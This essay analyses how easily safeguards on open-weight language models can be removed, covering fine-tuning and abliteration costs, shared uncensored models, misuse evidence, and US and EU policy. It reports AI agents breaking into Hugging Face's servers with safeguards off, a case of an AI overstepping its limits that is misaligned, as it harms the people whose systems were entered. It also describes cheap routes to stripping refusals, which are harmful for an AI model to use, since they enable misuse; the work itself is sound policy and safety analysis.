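Data could easily cost more than computing. Maiwald and colleagues assume in their $50 estimate that the attacker already has a suitable dataset, and they warn that this may not be so. O'Brien and colleagues suggested a figure of tens of thousands of dollars for good attack data, which would be hundreds of times the computing bill. If that is right, the number of training steps a safeguard withstands has little to do with the cost of defeating it, and developers should worry more about who can get the missing text.

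Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that much of the biological data generated by drug and biotechnology companies is proprietary, so access is already restricted. Open biological tools and data, including those from universities, are the greater concern.

Assembling the data also takes expertise. Someone who can find the right papers on a dangerous procedure, and tell which are reliable, already knows much of what the retrained model would explain. So the people who would gain most from the model are the least able to build the dataset. This makes data a strong barrier as long as specialists don't share their datasets or retrained models.

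Running the training takes a different skill, which is becoming less scarce. Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers may currently be unable to fine-tune a language model. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this expertise a fragile barrier because AI companies are explicitly trying to build models that can automate AI research. An attacker with a capable AI agent could have it do the engineering, and would then mainly have to pay for computing.

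The argument is persuasive for the engineering, because a failed training job usually produces an error message that an agent can read before trying again. It is less persuasive for judging the result, because an agent that lacks the same dangerous knowledge can't tell whether the retrained model's answers are correct. A hosted agent might also refuse to help or draw attention to the user. The attacker could instead use an open agent whose refusals someone had already removed. In that case, a model that was easy to tamper with would make it easier to tamper with a more resistant one.

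Failed attempts multiply the computing bill. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each attack in *TamperBench*. Forty full-length runs would cost around $1,500 on the 6.9-billion-weight model and $10,000 to $13,000 on the one with 50 billion active weights. An attacker who abandoned the bad settings early would pay much less.

In the protein models, damage to other abilities added little to these costs. A careless attacker can still ruin a language model, but the original download remains intact, so the attacker loses only the computing used in that attempt.

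Restoring filtered knowledge to a large model might therefore cost a few hundred dollars for someone who already has the data and the skill, and tens of thousands for someone who has to pay for both. Almost all of the difference comes from the data and the skill, which a count of training steps doesn't include.

### Paying once

Everyone can get around a safeguard even if removing it is expensive. If removal cost $100,000 and 10,000 people used the resulting model, the cost would average $10 each. More likely, one person or group would pay the full amount and everyone else would pay nothing.

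A high price can still help by reducing the number of people able to publish an unguarded copy, because the chance that at least one of them does so rises with their number. In the invented example of 1,000 would-be misusers, 100 would pay $500 to remove a safeguard and at most ten would pay $50,000. If each person willing to pay had a 5% chance of publishing, the probability of a public copy would be above 99% at $500 and at most about 40% at $50,000. The example understates the risk because it counts only would-be misusers, while the people who publish altered models are often hobbyists, campaigners and researchers, who might do the work for their own reasons.

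People already routinely share models whose refusals have been removed. Hugging Face now has at least 6,000 abliterated models, and they outnumber models whose guardrails were removed by other methods, according to research from NCITE, an American counterterrorism research consortium, cited by WXXI News.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used his removal software to make more than 3,500 models, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. That would average about 3,700 downloads per model. These are his own figures, and the download count can exceed the number of people, since one person may download several versions and automated systems download files too. By comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone was getting more than three million downloads a month.

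Attackers can also choose which model to start from. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 that found the model only a few months behind leading closed models in capability but far behind them in safety. A developer who makes one model harder to tamper with does little to stop an attacker who can download another that has weaker safeguards and is good enough for the attacker's purpose.

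### Limits of the sharing argument

A group planning a mass killing has good reasons to keep a retrained model secret, since publishing it could attract police attention and let defenders study it. But someone who isn't planning an attack might publish one. Weidmann objects on principle to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and told WXXI News that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structure forever". A virologist might restore missing biology knowledge for legitimate research and publish the more useful model. Retrained models are therefore most likely to stay secret when the restored knowledge has few legitimate uses.

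Hosting sites can make altered models harder to find by removing them or limiting access to them. Casper and colleagues say that such sites struggle to identify the models that break their rules, partly because they host so many. Weidmann is preparing to keep his software available if Hugging Face takes abliterated models down. If the main site removed an altered model, a determined person could easily get a copy elsewhere, but the removal could still deter people who wouldn't spend long looking for one.

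A safeguard also gives defenders time before anyone breaks it, even if people share unguarded copies afterward. Security researchers told WXXI News that companies using closed models to find and fix software flaws may still be ahead of attackers who use open ones, and the extra time could prolong that lead. The delay would end for everyone, however, as soon as the first unguarded copy became public.

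Most downloads of altered models may also be harmless. Noam Schwartz of Alice says people use models without guardrails for cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, says the police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Some people on X say they use them to generate pornography. Ordinary safeguards can hinder defensive work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack, so Hugging Face used open-weight models to help, according to CBS News.

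The number of downloads is therefore a poor measure of harm, but even a rare misuser could be a serious problem. If each of the 13 million downloads came from a different person, and one person in a million were dangerous, there would be 13 dangerous people among them.

### What different attackers would pay

*Curious users* want to see what a model will say and may spend an evening on it, but no money. Having to run even a $50 training job would deter most of them, but they could still download a copy someone else has already modified, so their access depends mainly on how easily they can find one. Some curious users could still do harm. Hunter worries less about the information than about the enthusiasm of some abliterated models, which praise a violent plan as a great idea and might encourage someone who has no other social contact.

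A fraud ring will pay $5,000 to remove a model's safeguards if it expects to earn more than that. It doesn't need specialist scientific knowledge, only a model that writes well and doesn't refuse. WXXI News reports that when a member of a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, another recommended Weidmann's software. Criminals can also sell the altered model, and 500 customers paying $100 each would cover a removal that cost $50,000. To deter sellers, a safeguard would have to make removal cost more than the whole market would pay, which is much harder than making it cost more than one buyer would pay.

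Resistance could make the most difference against a *small group or lone individual planning mass casualties*. The computing costs in the table would not stop anyone seriously preparing such an attack. Needing a specialist to collect the data and check the answers might stop them, because a group without expertise in biology can't easily recruit a specialist in secret. This protection would largely disappear if somebody published a model with the knowledge restored.

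A *state* can pay any price in the table, employ its own specialists and, in some cases, train a comparable model from scratch, so Guerra expects little from model safeguards alone. According to RAND's strategy, a state or well-funded group is more likely to respond if the whole attack costs more or if it is more likely to get caught.

Tamper resistance is therefore most useful against people who intend grave harm and have some money but little expertise, and then only if the safeguard withholds knowledge from them.

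### Evidence of real misuse

The clearest documented harm from altered open models involves images. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation among others, report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Altered models can therefore spread widely and cause serious harm without a large organisation behind them. Image generation is an imperfect guide to weapons, though, because the image is itself the harm, while a model's answer about a weapon is only an early step towards making one.

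For text models, the public evidence is mostly anecdotal. Casper and colleagues mention research that identified variants tuned specifically for malicious tasks, but this doesn't show how much damage the variants did. WXXI News reports that the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that studies terrorism, found a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. The person may have been boasting, and the claim doesn't show whether the AI's answers were correct or whether a search engine would have given the same ones.

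There are better records of misuse for closed models than for open ones. CBS News reports that Anthropic revealed in September 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and that it had banned and reported accounts misusing its AI. Anthropic could detect this only because it hosts the model. More known cases may therefore involve closed models even if open models are no safer, but the lack of records for open models is not evidence that they are often misused.

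No catastrophe has yet shown how much a safeguard would have helped. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats such an attack as still to come and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how it may happen. Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. She also says researchers find it very hard to test whether a model would help someone through the whole process of building a weapon, and rely on snapshots of separate parts.

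Developers have done little to fill the gap. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four kinds of evaluation suited to the particular risks of open models. They reviewed 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and found that one met the standards for all four kinds and most met none.

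The largest unknown is how many people would give up as the money and time needed to undo a safeguard increase. Researchers could measure part of this safely by filtering a harmless subject out of a model and giving volunteers with different levels of expertise a budget to restore it. The money and time they spent, and the share who gave up, would be a more useful measure of a safeguard than the number of training steps it withstands. The experiment could not show how many dangerous people have the same skills and budgets as the volunteers who succeeded.

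## What governments, companies and advocates have concluded

Governments and companies have had to decide what to do about open models, though nobody has measured how many dangerous people would be stopped by safeguards that are harder to remove. Some want developers to hold back models above a certain level of danger. Others want developers to stay free to release models while officials watch for harm. European rules require developers of the most powerful models to consider tampering before release, and some American lawmakers have taken an interest in how altered models spread. Each position depends on a belief about how well safeguards can withstand tampering, which its supporters don't always state.

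### Holding back dangerous models

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as leading American models. In the debate that followed, technology companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, and critics accused it of trying to shield its closed models from competition.

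Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning cyberattacks or biological attacks. He wants mandatory safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models such as those from start-ups and universities.

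Amodei has doubts about guardrails on open weights, but he does not claim that they can never work. He leaves that question to the mandatory tests he proposes. A mandatory test has little effect unless a model can fail it, so his proposal implies that developers would hold back some open models. He does not say how dangerous a model would have to be for them to do so.

Whether this conclusion follows depends on how evaluators run the test. If they test an open model with its refusals intact, it could pass and then become dangerous within an hour of release. To catch this, they would have to try retraining the model for harmful uses before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A tamper-resistant model could then pass because its safeguards had survived, so the rule would reward effective defences without requiring evaluators to assume that any exist.

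Amodei also gives a reason not to rely on defences outside the model. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus using widely available materials, while defending against the virus would take years even in the best case, such as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, a safeguard that lasted only a few months would not give defenders enough time.

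Amodei's proposal needs international agreement, since attackers can download a model from any country. He accepts this and thinks the Chinese government might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons, because prevention is in China's interest too.

Writers who agree that safeguards will fail can still disagree about restricting release. A column in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argued that publishing ever more powerful open models is unwise because someone will remove the safeguards from each one. It cited the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents were running with safeguards switched off, as a preview of what models without safeguards could do. Another Lawfare column called keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommended strengthening cybersecurity across government and business instead.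 Research on tamper resistance can't settle the columns' disagreement over whether anyone can stop dangerous models from spreading.

It may already be too late to keep one level of hacking ability out of open models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on November 20 that describes an American developer's findings from September. The developer found that the newest open model from Zhipu, the Chinese company behind Z.AI, could by itself build complete cyber exploits, which are code that takes advantage of software flaws. It rated this ability as comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model that the committees say was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A government that set its danger line at that level could now only try to prevent the release of something more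 dangerous.

### Free release and watching for harm

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, made the fullest official argument for free release in a July 2024 study that President Biden had ordered the year before. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but also too little to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the risks, and act if the risks grew.

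NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, so a release could be acceptable even if anyone could remove the model's safeguards. But its conclusion depended on officials noticing a growing danger early enough to act.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his administration has also favoured free release. His executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to qualify. Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for publishing a model.

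On August 4, officials described the vetting plan to leading AI companies. Open models would be exempt, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, relayed American press reports that officials might review open models later if their capabilities made a breakthrough (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026). The White House did not intend to publish the details.

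The exemption was still in place in late November. *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quoted a White House official on November 24 as describing "strong support" for open-weight models as the administration's long-standing policy.

American policy has therefore kept NTIA's preference for free release but weakened the monitoring that was meant to accompany it. Some monitoring continues. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open model so far, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. But an assessment after release can't prevent people from downloading the model. The voluntary scheme selects models by their cyber abilities, so even if it included open models, it might miss one whose main danger was in biology.

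Exempting open models from testing could be justified if testing would delay useful releases without making anyone safer. This is more plausible for weak models than for those near the frontier, but a capability threshold would already exempt weak models. Near the frontier, testing is also more important for an open model than for a closed one, because the open model's developer can't correct a problem after release.

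### The industry letter

In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24, the companies defending open weights acknowledged that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They did not claim that safeguards would hold. They opposed a ban, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use.

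The letter had 77 signatories after three days, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. By August 2 it had 235, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). EleutherAI, where several of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance* worked, is also on the later list.

The signatories say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also expect open weights to help researchers find weaknesses and improve safeguards, as happened when Qi and colleagues tested TAR.

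The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This makes sense for common, limited harms such as fraud, because officials can observe a pattern and respond. But it is a poor rule for a harm that might happen once and kill many people. By the time such a harm occurred, the model would be on thousands of computers, and the government could do little beyond limiting future releases and strengthening other defences.

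Even a documented attack may not show what tamper resistance could have prevented. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for probing computer systems, powered by a DeepSeek model. Investigators would need to know whether the attacker had removed any safeguards, and whether the original model would have refused to help. Companies pay for the same kind of probing to find their own weaknesses, so even a model with its safeguards intact might have helped the attacker.

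Supporters of free release could, without contradiction, accept that future models may be too dangerous to release and still oppose restrictions now, as long as somebody measures the danger before release. The signatories call for rigorous evaluation and ask governments to invest in the tools for it, but they do not ask for mandatory tests.

### American open models and Chinese ones

Much of Washington's recent activity concerns where a model comes from. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). An order made public in October barred DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. The House committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and contracts, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models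 powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. They also recommend a national initiative to build American open-weight models. By late November the administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Straits Times.

One of the House Homeland Security Committee's arguments is that Zhipu's model has weak safeguards, which it warns anyone can strip for "a few thousand dollars in compute". That is more than many published demonstrations of refusal removal cost, but a criminal group could still afford it. This argument does not support the committees' remedies, however. Barring a model from government computers can protect the government from hidden behaviour in the model or dependence on its supplier, but it doesn't prevent attackers outside government from stripping the model's safeguards. An American replacement would be as easy to strip unless its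 developer had found a better safeguard.

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes a bargain in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. Leading AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In exchange, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute believes that some models can be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish, though it admits the range of such models may be narrow.

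Better safeguards could widen that range by letting a more capable model pass, but only if the evaluators tested the model by tampering with it. The institute mentions tests showing that Chinese models are much easier to jailbreak than American ones. Someone with the weights can remove the refusals, so this difference matters much less to an evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to publish than to a company choosing a chatbot.

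### Whether hosted models share the weakness

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open weights to keep people from retraining models for harm does not address the real weakness. Many companies that keep their weights private still let customers fine-tune the model through an online service. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a customised version, and the customer uses it without receiving the weights.

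Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites an experiment in which Qi et al. (2024) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten examples and for less than $0.20. The same approach worked on Meta's open Llama 2. Gomes concludes that restricting the distribution of weights addresses one route to harmful fine-tuning but doesn't fix the underlying vulnerability.

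Open-weight models and hosted models that customers can customise can both learn harmful behaviour from very little training. But a company that hosts the customised model can inspect the training examples, test the result before the customer uses it, monitor its use and delete it if a problem appears later. The experiment shows that OpenAI's checks at the time were inadequate, but a host can fix its checks for every customer at once.

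These advantages depend on the host using them. A company that accepts any training data and never checks the results would provide little more protection than an open release. Gomes's argument is therefore a good reason to include fine-tuning services in safety rules, but a weaker reason to treat hosted and open models alike.

Gomes also argues that restrictions could push people towards less visible systems. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. He expects a similar effect if governments restrict open models without offering alternatives, especially in poorer countries that lack the hardware to train their own. The survey supports the claim that people get around inconvenient rules, but office workers' use of forbidden chatbots is weak evidence of how attackers would behave.

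Gomes would instead put controls in the hardware. Chips could certify what they are running, keep a log of training, and limit the computing power available to uncertified jobs. An international body would oversee the system, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear materials. Gomes acknowledges difficulties with older chips, large-scale certification and civil liberties.

Tampering also takes little computing, so a limit low enough to stop it would block much of the harmless fine-tuning that people do with open models. Hardware controls are better suited to detecting the very large training runs that create new models than small changes to existing ones.

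### European rules on testing and robustness

The European Union comes closest to requiring tamper resistance. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and heavier duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

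Under EU rules, open models get some exemptions if the developer doesn't charge for them and publishes the weights and information about how to use them. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that models with systemic risk do not qualify. The developer of a very powerful model must therefore still assess and reduce its risks, even if the weights are published.

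The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, although the Commission can also designate models below that line. At six operations per active weight for each token, the training of DeepSeek V3 comes to:

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

That is about a third of the threshold. Gomes similarly argues that smaller models, which can run on ordinary hardware, may escape the most demanding rules. Training compute is easy to count before release, but it becomes a less reliable measure of danger as developers learn to build better models with less compute.

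Developers can follow a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, to comply with the EU's AI Act. A group of experts led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drew up its Safety and Security chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories commit to safety measures that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. They must also take account of how they release and distribute the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

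The code's examples of safety measures include training the model to refuse harmful requests and widening access in stages. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a version of staged access in which registered users first use the model through the developer's servers, and wider access follows if monitoring goes well. Refusal training alone could hardly count as robust against fine-tuning for an open model. Staged access, which Z.AI used for GLM-5.3, helps only until the weights are public.

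Developers must also consider changes outside the model. Gilbert + Tobin says a risk assessment should include forecasts of algorithmic efficiency and of the availability of computing power and data. These forecasts are particularly important for open-weight models, whose resistance to tampering can only fall after release.

The code is based on the belief that some safeguards resist tampering better than others and that developers can measure the difference. The evidence supports this, since data filtering has outlasted defences added after pretraining. It is still unclear how much robustness is "sufficient". A sensible reading is that it depends on how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. A model that would be acceptably safe even after retraining needs little tamper resistance, but a defence that costs $50 to remove isn't sufficient for a model that would help someone cause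 mass casualties.

The code's influence also depends on who signs it. Mistral, a French company that publishes open models, signed in 2025, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the AI Act if it offers its models in the EU, but it can try to show compliance another way.

### Responsibility for altered copies

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on whether the original developer of an open model or someone who modifies it is responsible for the modified model under the AI Act. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the Act.

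According to the law firm Freshfields, a model's original developer remains its provider even when someone else's website hosts the file. Anyone who modifies the model also becomes a provider if the change significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission assumes this has happened when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold.

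Attacks fall far below it. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models, the number of weights was the same as in pretraining, so the share of computing depends only on the number of tokens:

$$\frac{6ND_{\text{attack}}}{6ND_{\text{pretraining}}} = \frac{305\ \text{million}}{550\ \text{billion}} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}800}$$

An attacker would have to train about 600 times longer to reach a third of the computing used to train the original model. Someone who doesn't know that amount can use a fixed figure instead. For a model with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the figure as a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is more than 250,000 times the computing used in that attack. Removing a model's refusals may involve no training at all.

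Gomes calls this a blind spot, because the most dangerous changes need the least computing. That is a fair description of the threshold, but lowering it would do little to stop attackers, because someone who removes a model's safeguards to commit a crime won't send the Commission a technical description of it. It would mostly burden businesses that adapt models for ordinary work.

The gap matters more for accidents. If a company weakens a model's refusals through ordinary fine-tuning, it usually won't count as a provider with a duty to check under the guidelines. Gomes suggests testing a model's safety again after modification. Honest companies would comply if this were required, and a short standard test of refusals would cost them little. He also notes that the EU's revised product liability rules can make companies that deploy altered models responsible for harm, which gives businesses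 a reason to check but won't deter an anonymous hobbyist.

California had a sharper dispute over the same problem in 2024. SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, would have required developers to take reasonable care that neither their models nor altered copies posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critics argued that no developer could control what strangers did with its weights, so the bill would discourage open release. Legislators limited the requirement that developers be able to shut down a model to copies the developers controlled, and provided that anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a copy would become responsible for it.

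Under the bill, the original developer would have remained responsible for cheap tampering. This made sense if the developer could foresee that people would strip the model's safeguards, but it left unclear what reasonable care meant when no reliable defence existed. A court might have been satisfied if the developer had seriously tested the worst case and judged the stripped model safe enough. Or it might have decided that publishing a dangerous model with removable safeguards was careless in itself. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court ruled on the question.

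SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed a year later, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It applies to those who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it doesn't cover a person who removes the refusals from someone else's model. It also doesn't require safeguards to survive tampering. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also focuses on companies that develop the largest models. Both laws can make a developer's reasoning public, but a developer of open models could comply without making its safeguards tamper-resistant.

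### Controlling distribution

Policymakers can also try to make altered models harder to get. In late April 2026, NCITE, the counterterrorism research consortium, showed members of the House how models behave after abliteration. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said afterwards that he was frightened by how readily available the software was, according to WXXI News. The recommendations in the House committees' November report instead concern American alternatives, knowing which models organisations use, sharing information about threats, illicit copying, and lasting rules with allies.

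Hosting sites can act without a new law. According to WXXI News, the International AI Safety Report notes that sites such as Hugging Face can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. In 2022, Hugging Face restricted and then blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an online forum known for abuse.

That standard fits a model built to write malware better than it fits an abliterated one, whose maker can point to legitimate uses. To remove abliterated models, a site would need a rule about missing safeguards rather than harmful purpose. It would then have to decide what to do with raw models that developers publish before any refusal training. Researchers commonly use these raw models, which may also answer harmful requests.

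Enforcement would become harder once it began. Many makers advertise their models as abliterated or uncensored, so a site can find them by searching for those words. If the site deleted every model labeled this way, makers could drop the labels. The House Homeland Security Committee warns of a related problem with Chinese models, which people can adapt, rename and build into other products without disclosing their origin. A site could test uploads automatically for refusals, but running thousands of large models would be expensive, and the tests would produce many false alarms.

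Removing shared copies of models that have been stripped of their safeguards could reduce casual misuse even if the safeguards were weak and removal did little to stop criminals. It would help more if safeguards were difficult to strip, because there would be few unguarded copies to remove, and others would then have to repeat the work of making them. With today's refusal training, anyone can replace a deleted copy within minutes.

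### Rules that ask too much or too little

A law could require open models to keep their safeguards under any fine-tuning. No developer could comply, so the law would ban open release even if lawmakers called it a safety standard. A requirement to withdraw a model after release would have the same effect.

A government that wants such a ban for models above some level of danger should say so, because a ban and a technical standard need different justifications. Supporters of a ban would have to explain why its benefits outweigh losing the privacy, research and competition that open models provide, and how it would work when developers in other countries continue to publish. If the government presents the ban as a standard, the legislature can avoid those arguments, and developers may waste effort trying to meet the standard.

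Even a vague requirement that models be "sufficiently robust" could prevent anyone from publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk. In *TamperBench*, harmful fine-tuning overcame the refusals of all 21 models, so if the Commission interpreted the phrase as requiring refusals to survive that kind of attack, no model would pass. Many models could still pass if the Commission accepted that a model was safe enough without refusals.

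A weak requirement, by contrast, could create false confidence. If a regulator asked for evidence that a model withstands 500 steps of fine-tuning but let the developer choose the attacks, the developer could pass by testing only those its defence was built to resist. It would then have official grounds for calling the model tamper-resistant, and customers and lawmakers might rely on that claim.

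A pass mark would also affect which defences developers build. Obstructing the first few hundred steps of further training is much cheaper than rebuilding a model without dangerous data. If both earned the same certificate, a company with no other reason to filter its data would choose the cheaper method. The pass mark would also become outdated as attacks improved, but the certificate would stay on the model's page.

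The test would be harder to game if outsiders chose the attacks and followed the advice of Qi and colleagues on testing defences. The regulator would also have to consider the data and expertise that a successful attack took, as well as the number of steps. These conditions would make testing more expensive, which is a reason to apply them only to models that could be dangerous without their safeguards.

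Regulators could also require developers to publish the results without setting a minimum level of resistance. A developer would have to disclose what its model could do after the strongest attack and what that attack cost, and justify its decision to publish the weights. This would not ban open release, and developers would gain little from a superficial defence because the report would include the attack that broke it. They could share dangerous details only with the regulator. But a developer willing to accept criticism could still publish a dangerous model, so disclosure can replace a limit on release only while the worst result remains tolerable.
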